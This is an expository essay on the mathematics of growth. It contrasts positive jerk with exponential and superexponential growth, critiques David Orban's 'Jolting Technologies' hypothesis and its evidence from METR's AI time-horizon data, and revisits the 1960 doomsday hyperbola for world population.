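# Jerk, the third derivative of technological progress, and how it differs from exponential growth

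## The third derivative, exponential growth and superexponential growth

The term "jerk" comes from mechanics, where velocity is the rate of change of position, acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, and jerk (or jolt) is the rate of change of acceleration. A passenger in a car feels steady acceleration as a constant push into the seat, and jerk as that push getting stronger or weaker.

Some writers on technology have borrowed these terms, replacing position with a capability curve, C(t), which measures what a technology can do over time. Velocity is then the pace of improvement, acceleration is the change in that pace, and positive jerk means that the acceleration is increasing. Positive jerk is easily mistaken for superexponential growth, which usually means growth whose proportional rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban,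 2025), a paper on AI progress, instead defines "superexponential growth" as growth with a positive third derivative. That definition includes ordinary exponential growth, which has positive jerk at every moment but a constant doubling time.

### Differences between whole numbers

No calculus is needed to see this. Suppose a capability doubles every year:

1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32

The yearly gains, or first differences, are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and correspond to velocity. The gains increase by 1, 2, 4 and 8. These second differences correspond to acceleration. They in turn increase by 1, 2 and 4, the third differences, which correspond to jerk. All three sequences are positive and double at each step, yet the process behind them doesn't change, since the capability simply doubles every year.

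The third difference is positive for any constant growth factor above 1, not just for doubling. If a quantity is multiplied by q each year, its third difference is (q − 1)³ times the starting value. At 10% growth a year, that is a thousandth of the starting value, which is still positive but may be too small to notice.

Now take the cubes:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

For the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and so on, the first differences are 7, 19, 37, 61, the second differences are 12, 18, 24, and the third differences are always 6, so the jerk is positive and constant. But the growth factors from one term to the next are 8, then about 3.4, then 2.4, then slightly under 2, and the twentieth cube is only 17% larger than the nineteenth. The proportional growth rate keeps falling, and any exponential, even one that grows by 1% a year, eventually overtakes the series.

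A series that really does outrun exponentials looks like this:

1, 2, 8, 64, 1024

Here the growth factors are 2, 4, 8, 16. *Exponential Growth Series and Benford's Law* (2016) reserves the name "super exponential" for series like this, whose growth factors themselves grow exponentially. The third differences, 45 and 854, are also positive. So the third difference can be positive whether a series grows more slowly than an exponential, exponentially, or faster than an exponential. The three kinds of series differ in how their growth factors behave.

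### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

For a smooth curve, derivatives take the place of differences. Write C' for velocity, C'' for acceleration and C''' for jerk. The exponential curve is C = e^(kt), where k is a constant, and each differentiation multiplies it by k:

C' = k e^(kt), C'' = k² e^(kt), C''' = k³ e^(kt)

If k is positive, all of these are positive, and so is every higher derivative. Each also grows exponentially at the same rate k. Positive jerk is a much weaker condition than exponential growth. It does rule out curves with constant acceleration, such as the distance a falling stone covers (proportional to t²), whose third derivative is zero.

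The growth rate is velocity divided by level, C'/C, so it measures improvement as a proportion of the current level. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, which for e^(kt) is k. A quantity growing at this rate doubles every ln 2/k units of time, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, give the example of a human population growing at 1.0% a year, which would double in 69 years. A quantity that doubles once a year has a continuous growth rate of 69.3% a year, rather than 100%, because the gains compound within the year.

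On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 500 to 1,000. The slope of a curve on this scale is its growth rate, since the derivative of ln C is C'/C. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so it appears as a straight line. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) plot the logarithm of long historical series against time and take a strong upward bend as the mark of "super-exponential" behaviour.

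The three series above have different shapes on such a plot. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 rises by one doubling at every step, so its line is straight. The cubes rise by 3, then 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0 doublings, so their line bends downward. The series 1, 2, 8, 64, 1024 rises by 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings, so its line bends upward.

Doubling times need care when growth is not exponential. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) argues that they should be used only for exponential growth. It gives the example of a hyperbola (a curve of the form 1/(T − t), which would reach infinity at the date T) that takes 540 years to double from the year 1000 but only 490 from the year 1100. Dividing ln 2 by the growth rate in the year 1000 gives about 750 years instead of 540, because the formula assumes that the growth rate stays constant, while the growth rate of a hyperbola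 keeps rising.

This is a sound objection to projecting a non-exponential curve forward with a single doubling time. It has less force against comparing doubling times measured over successive stretches of the curve to see how they change. Ord (2026) uses doubling times this way in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper on AI systems that help build better AI systems, and treats their shrinking towards zero as a useful marker of superexponential growth.

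### A test with two derivatives

Superexponential growth means that the growth rate C'/C is rising. Differentiating it gives

(C'/C)' = C''/C − (C'/C)²

and the right-hand side is positive exactly when

C·C'' > (C')²

This test does not involve C'''. For a rising curve, where C and C' are both positive, dividing both sides by C·C' gives C''/C' > C'/C, which means that velocity is growing proportionally faster than capability. In an exponential, the two grow at the same proportional rate. For the cubic curve t³, velocity grows at the proportional rate 2/t and capability at 3/t, so velocity always grows proportionally more slowly than capability.

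A version of this test for numbers measured at equal intervals compares the product of a term's two neighbours with the term's square. In the doubling series, 2 × 8 equals 4². In the cubes, 8 × 64 = 512, which is less than 27² = 729. In the fastest series, 2 × 64 = 128, which is more than 8² = 64. Three measurements are enough to apply the test, but with real data they are not enough to trust the result.

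Definitions of superexponential growth differ in whether they describe growth now or in the far future, which matters for finite data. Garrett (2012), in *Modes of growth in dynamic systems*, a paper on the physics of growing systems, calls growth superexponential when the growth rate is positive and currently rising. Ord's formal definition requires a curve to eventually overtake every exponential, so its growth rate must pass every fixed level. A technology whose growth rate climbs from 10% to 50% a year and then stays at 50% is superexponential during the climb by Garrett's definition, but never by Ord's.

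Only the local definition can be checked against a record of past progress, and Ord himself uses it when he describes a temporary phase of rising growth rates as super-exponential in shape. From here on, "superexponential" has this local meaning, except where the word is Orban's.

The result of the test also depends on the unit used to measure capability, and even on where that unit has its zero. Hüsler and Sornette, for instance, count an exponential plus a constant as "exponential". If the constant is positive, the growth rate of the total starts below that of the exponential part and rises towards it, so the total passes the test for superexponential growth even though the growing component is only exponential.

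### Four curves

The table applies this to four standard curves. The constants k, a and b are positive, time is greater than zero, and the last curve is defined only before the date T.

| Curve | Jerk | Growth rate | Time to double from date t |
|---|---|---|---|
| t³ | positive (always 6) | 3/t, falling | 0.26t, lengthening |
| e^(kt) | positive (k³ e^(kt)) | k, constant | ln 2/k, constant |
| e^(at+bt²) | positive and rising | a + 2bt, rising steadily | shrinking, but above zero at every date |
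| 1/(T − t) | positive (6/(T − t)⁴) | 1/(T − t), rising without limit | (T − t)/2, zero at date T |

Jerk has the same sign in every row, so its sign doesn't distinguish the types of growth. The growth rate does, because it falls in the first row, is constant in the second, and rises in the last two.

Those last two curves are both superexponential, but the hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t) would reach infinity at a finite date, while e^(at+bt²) never would. Ord illustrates the second curve with a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After ten months it would be doubling about every three weeks, and the doubling time would keep getting shorter, yet the measure would always be finite. Ord makes the point because in a common family of economic models, any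 growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic. A reader who knows only those models would see three months of rising growth rates and conclude that a vertical asymptote lay ahead.

### Positive jerk is neither sufficient nor necessary

The cubic curve has positive jerk everywhere, but its growth rate falls everywhere, so positive jerk is not sufficient for superexponential growth. A less artificial example is the S-curve that many technologies follow, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens out below a ceiling. In the logistic curve, the standard version, the growth rate falls from the start because any progress reduces the room left below the ceiling. Its jerk is still positive until it reaches about 21% of the ceiling. During that period, the sign of the third derivative alone cannot distinguish a technology that will level off from one that will grow toward infinity.

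To see why the sign of the jerk is such a poor guide, write g for the growth rate, so that C' = gC, and differentiate twice more. The result is

C'''/C = g³ + 3g·g' + g''

where g' is the speed at which the growth rate is changing and g'' is the change in that speed. The first term, g³, is there even if the growth rate never moves. It is the whole of the jerk of an exponential. For t³ the three terms are 27/t³, −27/t³ and 6/t³. The falling growth rate contributes a negative amount that exactly cancels the first term, and the small remainder is positive only because the fall is levelling off.

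The same formula gives the other half of the matter. The jerk can be negative while the growth rate is rising, provided g'' is negative enough to outweigh the other two terms. This happens when a growth rate steps up quickly and then levels off. Here is a series that anyone can check by hand, with growth of 10%, 12%, 50%, 55% and 56% in successive years:

100, 110, 123.2, 184.8, 286.4, 446.8

The growth rate rises every year, so the series is superexponential throughout. The first differences are 10, 13.2, 61.6, 101.6 and 160.4. The second differences are 3.2, 48.4, 40.0 and 58.8. The third differences are 45.2, −8.4 and 18.7. The negative value occurs because the jump in the growth rate from 12% to 50% raised the second difference to 48.4, and the smaller rise to 55% that followed was not enough to keep it from falling to 40.0.

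A smooth curve behaves the same way. Suppose the growth rate follows an S-curve from 10% to 50% a year, with the middle four-fifths of the rise taking about thirteen months. (In symbols, g = 0.1 + 0.4/(1 + e^(−4t)), with t in years.) The jerk is then negative for about eight months, while the growth rate climbs from 36% to 49%. Growth is superexponential throughout that period, which the test C·C'' > (C')² correctly identifies and the sign of the third derivative does not.

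This example depends on the growth rate rising quickly. If the same rise took four times as long, g'' would be too small to matter and the jerk would stay positive throughout. Garrett derives an S-shaped path for the growth rate of a system that draws on an expanding supply of energy or material. Substituting his curve into the formula above gives positive jerk at every point, because the growth rate in his equation never rises quickly enough to make the jerk negative.

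Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly follow this shape as AI systems carry out more of the research themselves. Progress would begin at an exponential rate set by human researchers. The growth rate would climb as machines took over more of the work, then settle at a higher constant level, making progress exponential again, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Later, the curve would flatten as capability neared its ceiling. Ord notes that the yearly increase in the growth rate would shrink towards the end of the climb. He does not work out the jerk, and whether it would turn negative depends on how quickly the growth rate climbed.

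In the limiting case, called a trend break, the growth rate switches from one constant value to another at a single moment. On a logarithmic scale this appears as two straight lines that meet at a corner, with exponential growth on either side. If the new rate is higher, doubling times will be shorter at the end of the record than at the beginning, just as they would be if the growth rate had risen steadily, but a trend break gives no reason to expect them to keep shrinking.

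Superexponential growth must have positive jerk at some point if it continues long enough. Its growth rate never falls below some positive level, so its acceleration increases without limit, which is impossible if jerk is never positive. Exponential and cubic growth also have positive jerk, so positive jerk alone does not show that growth is superexponential.

### What the third derivative of the logarithm adds

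The third derivative of ln C, unlike that of C, carries information about superexponential growth. The first derivative of ln C is the growth rate, g. The second, g', is positive when growth is superexponential. The third, g'', shows whether the rise in the growth rate is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down.

Technologies whose growth rates are all rising can still differ in the third derivative of the logarithm. If the yearly rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, they rise steadily and the third derivative is zero, as in the curve e^(at+bt²). If they are 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the third derivative is positive, as it is along a hyperbola. If they are 10%, 30%, 40% and 45%, the third derivative is negative, and growth is still superexponential, but the rates seem to be approaching a plateau. Forecasts based on these three similar histories would soon be far apart.

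Even this derivative can mislead on its own. For t³, the third derivative of the logarithm is 6/t³, which is positive, although t³ grows more slowly than any exponential. The derivative is positive because the growth rate is falling more and more slowly. The sign of g'' is relevant to an acceleration of growth only when g' is known to be positive.

The third derivative is harder to measure than the second. A second difference combines three measurements with weights 1, −2 and 1, and a third difference combines four with weights −1, 3, −3 and 1. If the measurements have independent errors of equal size, the typical error of a second difference is about 2.4 times that of a single measurement, and the typical error of a third difference is about 4.5 times.

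Suppose a yearly capability score is uncertain by about 10%, or roughly 0.1 in its logarithm. Three yearly scores then give the change in the growth rate with an error of about 24 percentage points, and four give the change in that change with an error of about 45 percentage points. If the growth rate really were rising by 10 percentage points a year, even the three-score estimate would be too noisy to show it. More data points and a longer record help, but at any given level of noise, an analyst can establish that a growth rate has risen well before establishing that its rise is accelerating.

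## David Orban's hypothesis that AI progress has positive jerk

In an October 2019 podcast talk, Orban, a technologist, investor and speaker, described some technologies as "jolting". He argued that their acceleration keeps increasing, like that of a rocket with its engines at full power. The rocket's thrust stays the same while it burns propellant and grows lighter, so its acceleration, which is thrust divided by mass, increases. He also argued that the world is less ready for these technologies than for ones that merely grow exponentially.

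The rocket has positive jerk from ignition, but it illustrates superexponential growth poorly. Suppose it starts from rest, with no gravity or air resistance, and distance covered stands for capability. The proportional growth rate of that distance falls until the rocket has burnt about 83% of its launch mass, and then rises. (If C is the distance and L is the natural logarithm of launch mass divided by present mass, the rate rises when C·C'' > (C')², which becomes e^L − 1 − L > L² and holds once L passes 1.79.) If propellant makes up less than about 83% of the launch mass, the rate never starts to rise.

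### The posts of 2020

The written version of the talk, which Orban dates to September 2020 in his own list of posts, contains something much stronger than positive jerk. There Orban gives 2^x as the formula for accelerating technologies and 2^(2^x) for jolting ones. For x from 0 to 4, the second formula runs

2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536

and the growth factors are 2, 4, 16 and 256. The growth rate itself doubles at every step. He adds, correctly, that an exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a jolting technology still curves upward. That is superexponential growth on anyone's definition.

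Some of his examples fit the formula better than others. Quantum computers fit it best, at least on his premises that the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) grows exponentially and that output grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Output would then grow as an exponential of an exponential. For DNA sequencing he offers two prices, $3 billion for a human genome in 2000 and about $1,000 at the time of writing. Two prices determine only an average rate, here a halving about every eleven months, so they are also consistent with a steady exponential decline.

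In other posts, "jolting" seems to mean faster than Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Orban's November 2020 post *Intel Is Jolting* discusses Intel's plan to make AI systems about a thousand times more powerful by 2025 through fourfold improvements in each of five areas. He points out that a thousandfold gain in five years is many times faster than Moore's law. However, a constant doubling time of six months would produce the same gain.

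Orban came closest to a testable forecast when he wrote about AI computing power. ZME Science reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2019 had identified two periods, with computing power doubling every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. The 3.4-month figure also appears in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). In his February 2020 post *Jolting AI*, Orban preferred to see a continuous increase in acceleration, and asked whether the doubling time would shrink to weeks or hours.

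That October, Orban (2020) gave figures for the hypothesis in *NVIDIA Proves That AI Is Jolting*. He wrote that the chip maker NVIDIA was now quoting a doubling time of two months for "AI power", compared with the four months he attributed to Stanford two years earlier. If the doubling time halved every two years, it would reach about one month around 2022. Such growth has the form 2^(2^x), where x counts two-year periods. This is a real prediction, although he called it vague and said he had very few data points.

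Orban's own later figures count against the hypothesis. *Shortening Doubling Rates Are The Engine of AGI Progress*, an undated later post, puts the growth of AI compute at close to a factor of ten per year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. That is slower than the two months of 2020 and far slower than the one month he had forecast, which would mean a factor of about 4,000 per year. The comparison is rough, because NVIDIA's "AI power" and the later post's "AI compute" may be different quantities. Orban nonetheless wrote that the doubling time was shortening, although by the numbers he chose it had not. He cited a ten-millionfold improvement by NVIDIA in ten years, where a "merely exponential" trend would have brought less than a thousandfold. But an exponential with a constant doubling time of about five months also produces a ten-millionfold improvement in ten years.

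### The paper of July 2025

The paper gives the idea a name, the Jolting Technologies Hypothesis, and replaces 2^(2^x) with the positive third derivative. Orban proposes that AI capability may go through sustained periods in which C''' is above zero, and offers two quantities for measuring them. The "jolt magnitude" is

J = C'''/C

where the division by C is meant to make technologies on different scales comparable. The dimensionless version is

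J_N = C'''·C/(C'·C'')

He names several causes. The time between having an idea and acting on it shrinks. AI improvements compound from one iteration to the next. Advances in hardware, algorithms and data reinforce one another, which he represents by adding up the third derivatives of the separate factors, each with a weight, together with terms for their interactions. Against these he sets a damping term for limited resources such as energy, computing power, money and talent:

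J_effective = J·(R_max − R)/R_max

Here R is the current use of the scarcest resource and R_max is the maximum sustainable use. The jolt is halved when R is half of R_max and is zero when R equals R_max.

Orban also offers indirect evidence from forecasting. Estimates of when artificial general intelligence will arrive have tended to move earlier on sites such as Metaculus, where users forecast future events. He suggests that the forecasters may have assumed merely exponential growth. That is possible, but they would also have had to move their estimates earlier if progress was exponential and they had underestimated its rate.

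### What J and J_N measure

For the exponential e^(kt), J equals k³. With time in years, J is about 0.04 for Moore's law, 0.33 for a quantity that doubles every year and 9 for one that doubles every four months. J is therefore larger for faster exponentials, but its sign gives no more information than the sign of C'''.

The problem seems to start with Orban's description of exponential growth, in which "acceleration might be constant or proportional to velocity". Only the second is right, and since velocity keeps growing, acceleration does too, which means exponential growth has positive jerk. Its relative growth rate is constant, however, so it is a counterexample to his claim that his definition "implies that the growth rate itself is accelerating".

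J_N is more useful. It equals C'''/C'' divided by C'/C, so it compares the proportional growth rate of acceleration with that of capability. In an exponential, both grow at the rate k, so J_N is 1. For t^n it is (n − 2)/n, which is always below 1, and for the hyperbola 1/(T − t) it is 3. J_N also handles the S-curve better than J does, because when a logistic curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, J is still positive but J_N has fallen to 0.64.

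A J_N above 1 indicates superexponential growth for the curves just listed, but this test fails for others. The curve cosh(kt), the average of a growing exponential e^(kt) and a decaying one e^(−kt), is flat at time zero. Its growth rate then climbs towards k as the decaying part fades, so its growth is superexponential throughout, yet its J_N is exactly 1. The curve sinh(kt), half the difference between the same two exponentials, also has a J_N of exactly 1, although its growth rate falls towards k.

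The table adds a simpler ratio, C·C''/(C')², which comes straight from the test for superexponential growth in the previous section. (Time and k are positive, n is greater than 2, and the hyperbola is defined before the date T. J is positive in every row.)

| Curve | Growth rate | J_N | C·C''/(C')² |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(kt) | constant | 1 | 1 |
| t^n | falling | (n − 2)/n | (n − 1)/n |
| 1/(T − t) | rising | 3 | 2 |
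| cosh(kt) | rising | 1 | above 1 |
| sinh(kt) | falling | 1 | below 1 |
| t·e^(kt) | falling | below 1 | below 1 |

The mismatch arises because J_N exceeds 1 when C''/C is rising, and C''/C equals g² + g', where g is the growth rate. When g rises, g² rises too, but if the rise in g is slowing, g' shrinks. For cosh(kt), the two changes cancel. With a sharper slowdown, J_N can turn negative even during superexponential growth, as it does for about eight months in the earlier example of a growth rate that climbs quickly from 10% to 50% a year.

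The last row is a curve that Orban himself puts forward, as an instance of superexponential growth of a different kind from his own. The growth rate of t·e^(kt) is k + 1/t, which falls at every date. With a doubling each year in place of e^(kt), the series is

2, 8, 24, 64, 160

and the growth factors are 4, 3, 2.7 and 2.5. The curve does pull further and further ahead of the plain exponential 2^t, which may be why he counted it, but its doubling times lengthen. Its third derivative is also positive, so it falls under his own definition too.

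The paper contradicts itself on doubling times. Orban first writes that a positive jolt is necessary but not sufficient for doubling times to shrink, and that the growth rate must also be rising. In the next paragraph, he writes that the growth rate does rise in a jolting system, and calls shrinking doubling times "a direct consequence of a positive jolt". The first statement is much closer to the truth, though "necessary" is too strong, because the jerk can be briefly negative while doubling times shrink.

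### The hypothesis as a claim about the growth rate

The hypothesis could instead say that the growth rate of AI capability is rising, which would keep most of what is interesting about it. The formula 2^(2^x) expressed this idea in 2020, and Orban's paper gives it as the condition for shrinking doubling times. The change would also make the hypothesis falsifiable, because ordinary exponential growth would contradict it.

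Of the proposed causes, shorter development cycles raise the growth rate only while they keep getting shorter. Suppose each cycle from idea to working system improves a technology by 10%. The technology then grows by 10% a year with one cycle a year, 21% with two, and 46% with four. If the cycles settle at three months, growth is exponential again, at 46% a year. Compounding is an even weaker explanation, because compounding at a fixed rate is exponential growth. It produces superexponential growth only if each improvement makes the next one proportionally larger or quicker.

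Interaction between hardware and algorithms can mislead in the same way. Suppose that capability is the product of two exponentials, with growth rates a and b. The product is an exponential with rate a + b, and its J is (a + b)³, or

a³ + b³ + 3ab(a + b)

The last term comes from the interaction, and when the two rates are equal, it makes up three quarters of the total. An analyst who followed the paper's scheme would find a large positive interaction and a strong jolt, even though the system's doubling time never changes. If capability is instead a sum of exponentials with different growth rates, its overall growth rate does rise, because the fastest part makes up a growing share of the sum, but it can't exceed that part's rate.

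The damping term is also in the wrong place. A rising curve with positive acceleration can level off only if its acceleration falls, which requires negative jerk for a while. The damping factor can shrink a positive J to zero, but it can't make it negative before the resource runs out. Suppose that J would be k³ without constraints and that resource use holds steady at 90% of the maximum. Then C''' = 0.1k³C, and the technology settles into exponential growth at about 46% of its unconstrained rate. At 100% the jerk is zero, so a technology that was accelerating continues to do so at a constant rate, even though its limiting resource is fully used.

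Orban distinguishes damping from the levelling-off of an S-curve, so he may not have intended the term to make growth level off. Still, it is odd for a limit to permit endless acceleration. If the same factor multiplies the growth rate instead, growth stops when the resource runs out. If resource use is also proportional to capability, the result is the ordinary logistic equation.

### Tests on simulated data

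The paper's "Empirical Evidence and Results" section contains no test on measured AI progress. In it, Orban describes what an analyst would do with a long-running benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems), and he states in both the abstract and the conclusion that empirical validation is still to come. His results come from Monte Carlo simulations, which try out a method on many random, computer-generated data sets with known properties.

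He generated artificial records of exponential, logistic and jolting growth and added noise. He then smoothed each record with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a low-degree polynomial to a moving window of points, and estimated the derivatives. A "hybrid detector" checked each record for a jolt using the relative size of peaks, a comparison with expected patterns, and the duration of the signal. The true positive rate is the share of jolting records that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags.

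The first three columns below show the results Orban reports. The other two, calculated from them, show the share of detections that would be correct if one record in ten, or one in two, contained a jolt.

| Noise | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct if 1 in 10 jolts | Correct if 1 in 2 jolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.05 | 68% | 95% |
| Medium | 0.92 | 0.08 | 56% | 92% |
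| High | 0.85 | 0.15 | 39% | 85% |

If 20 of 200 high-noise records contained a jolt, the detector would catch 17 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 180, so 17 of its 44 detections, or 39%, would be correct. If only one record in a hundred contained a jolt, about 5% of detections would be correct. Nobody knows how common jolts are among real technologies, so a detection in a noisy series would mean little without other evidence.

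The two error rates are equal in every row. A threshold tuned to balance missed jolts against false alarms could produce this, but Orban doesn't explain it in the paper and refers readers to his code repository for the parameter settings.

A more basic problem is that the paper's definition of a jolt conflicts with how Orban tests the detector. By that definition an exponential is jolting, since its third derivative is positive, yet he treats a jolt found in exponential data as a false positive. A detector that measured the sign of C''' perfectly would flag every exponential record and so fail his test. If the exponential records count as negatives, the low false positive rates must come from something other than that sign, presumably the peaks, patterns and durations. In that case the simulations show that a program can recognise particular bursts built into artificial data, but not that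 real bursts of AI progress look like them.

*Research & Code Repository*, a page on Orban's website, lists three components: the Monte Carlo framework, an analysis based on AgentBench (a benchmark for AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks), and a toy model of governments that respond late to technological change. The page describes the AgentBench component as an application of jolt detection to "AI agent capabilities data". The paper states that the data in its AgentBench study were simulated, because Orban could not get a long enough consistent record of real performance.

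### Why third derivatives are hard to estimate

Real measurements would bring problems that can go unnoticed in artificial data. A third difference has about 4.5 times the typical error of a single measurement (√20, from the squared weights 1 + 9 + 9 + 1). Converting it to a third derivative also requires dividing by the cube of the interval between measurements.

Suppose a score starts at 100 and doubles every year, and each measurement has a typical error of 5 points. With yearly measurements, the first third difference is 100 and its error is about 22, so the jerk is clearly visible. With quarterly measurements, the error is still about 22, but the third difference is only 0.7 because the score changes so little from one quarter to the next. Converting the third difference to a jerk in points per year cubed means dividing by the cube of a quarter of a year. This multiplies both the difference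 and its error by 64, so the error is still much larger than the jerk.

If the analyst fits one smooth curve through all the measurements, measuring more often improves the estimate of a constant third derivative, but only slowly. Taking four times as many measurements over the same period roughly halves the error. Spreading the same number of measurements over twice the period cuts it to an eighth. This is a reason to prefer long records, and Orban asks for benchmarks with at least five years of data.

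AI benchmarks rarely last that long before the best systems approach the maximum score. Two of the measures Orban suggests, the general-knowledge test MMLU and accuracy on the image collection ImageNet, are percentages. A score that can't exceed 100% can't keep growing superexponentially, however the technology progresses. He proposes stopping before saturation or switching to a harder benchmark. But switching can introduce a step into the record if the scales don't match exactly. An upward step of 10 points in an otherwise flat series produces third differences of 10, −20 and 10, and a detector could mistake the first of these for a jolt.

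Smoothing reduces such errors, but widening the window to suppress more noise also flattens short bursts of progress. The estimates are worst at the ends of the record, where the filter has data on only one side, and for AI the recent end matters most.

The restated hypothesis is easier to test because testing it requires only the second derivative of the logarithm, and estimating that derivative means dividing by the square of the time interval instead of its cube.

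### The claim that METR's data confirmed the hypothesis

On 15 July 2025, within days of the paper's publication, Orban (2025) announced in *Jolting Technologies Hypothesis Confirmed in Real-Time* that real data had confirmed his hypothesis. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, had reported that the doubling time of AI's time horizon had fallen from seven months to four, he wrote, and this was "EXACTLY what 'jolting' means". The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, here 50%.

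METR's published findings were more tentative. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cited METR's earlier finding that the horizon on software tasks had doubled every seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". METR then used nine existing benchmarks to test whether other kinds of task showed similar trends, in areas such as mathematics, science questions, computer use and self-driving. It found doubling times of two to six months for software and reasoning tasks and about twenty months for Tesla's self-driving system. METR described all the domains as consistent with "exponential or slightly superexponential growth", but warned that the result for any single benchmark was fairly noisy.

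The four-month figure thus had two meanings. It was a possible doubling time since 2024 on METR's original tasks, which METR had raised in its first report, before the paper came out. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary, that possibility rested on only six data points. Four months was also the median doubling time across the nine benchmarks, which METR gave in the announcement that Orban reproduced. A median across different domains does not show that the doubling time fell from seven months in any one of them. METR also reported in the announcement that recent models such as OpenAI's o3 were above the seven-month trend, which was newer evidence for a speed-up.

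The paper defines the hypothesis as C''' > 0, and a time horizon with any constant doubling time meets that definition. METR's original seven-month trend was therefore already a confirmation. The fall in doubling time from seven months to four, even if it was real, does not affect whether the hypothesis holds, and a lengthening to ten months would not necessarily have refuted it.

The fall in doubling time from seven months to four supports the restated hypothesis, that the growth rate is rising, but isn't decisive. It could be part of a steady decline or the result of a single trend break, an explanation Orban had rejected for AI computing power in 2020. A third period would help to separate them. Doubling times of seven, four and then two months would suggest a continuing rise in the growth rate, while seven, four and four would suggest a break. An average over the whole record can't settle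 the question either. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still put the doubling time for the full series at 196 days, or about seven months, even with updated measurements for the newer models.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Human Flourishing In The Age Of AI And Robots*, a summary of Orban's September 2025 keynote in Dubai, again describes the hypothesis as an "acceleration of acceleration" with shrinking doubling times. The paper seems to have no published replies, and no other researcher appears to have tried the detector on measured AI progress. The posts on Orban's website, up to the May 2026 talk published as *Artificial Persons, Human Freedoms*, don't include such a test either.

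## World population and output: a growth rate that rose and then fell

World population is the best-known long series whose proportional growth rate rose. The rate increased over most of the last ten thousand years, with interruptions for wars and plagues, and began to fall in the late 1960s. Eight years before the decline began, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to the series in *Doomsday*, a short paper in *Science*, and calculated when the curve would reach infinity.

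### The doomsday hyperbola

The three were electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. They began with exponential growth, in which each person adds to the population at a fixed net rate (births minus deaths). Biologists often let that rate fall as a population grows, because animals compete for food and space, and the result is the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might differ, because they communicate and can form coalitions, so a larger population might cope better with nature. They therefore let the rate rise with the population N:

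N'/N = a₀N^(1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They estimated the three constants by least squares from 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The point 87% of the way through 2026 is Friday, 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. *Ingenious* (2020), a profile of him, calls the formula tongue-in-cheek.

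Since k is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the curve 1/(T − t), on which each doubling takes half the time remaining until T. Population on the curve doubles between 1827 and 1927, again by 1977, and again by 2002.

The typical gap between the curve and the 24 estimates was about 7%, which is small for two thousand years of history. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the population evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They thought that by 1960 it could be predicted to within ten years. However, the formula also puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, so it clearly fails for the distant past.

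The ± 5.50 years measures how precisely the data determine t₀ if the hyperbola is the right curve. It does not account for the chance that population will depart from the hyperbola.

### The turn in the growth rate

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assembled estimates of world population back to one million BC. These are the average growth rates for some intervals in his series, each with the doubling time it would imply if it stayed constant.

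| Interval | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1–200 | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1500–1600 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1700–1750 | 0.33% | 210 years |
| 1800–1850 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1900–1920 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1950–1960 | 1.82% | 38 years |
| 1960–1970 | 2.02% | 34 years |
| 1970–1980 | 1.86% | 37 years |
| 1980–1990 | 1.81% | 38 years |

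The table leaves out several setbacks. Population did not grow between 1200 and 1300, the time of the Mongol invasions, and it shrank in the century of the Black Death. It stopped growing again from 1600 to 1650. Someone in 1400 or 1650 who looked only at the recent past could reasonably have concluded that growth was over. Averages over longer periods remove most of this noise and show superexponential growth lasting thousands of years.

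Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, dates the peak in the population growth rate to 1968, at 2.1% a year, and says the rate has since fallen by half. Population still grew by 674 million in the 1960s, 757 million in the 1970s and 883 million in the 1980s, so the yearly additions were still increasing two decades after the growth rate peaked. The third difference of the four estimates from 1960 to 1990 is also positive, at 43 million. This is positive jerk with a falling growth rate, but the figure deserves little weight because it is less than 1% of the population and the 1990 estimate comes from a different source from the other three.

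Population growth rates showed earlier than population totals that the hyperbola had failed. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990, while Kremer's series has 3.0 and 5.3 billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. By then the growth rate had been below its peak for a quarter of a century. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by 1.91% a year in the 1970s and 2.38% in the 1980s, but it grew by 1.86% and 1.81%.

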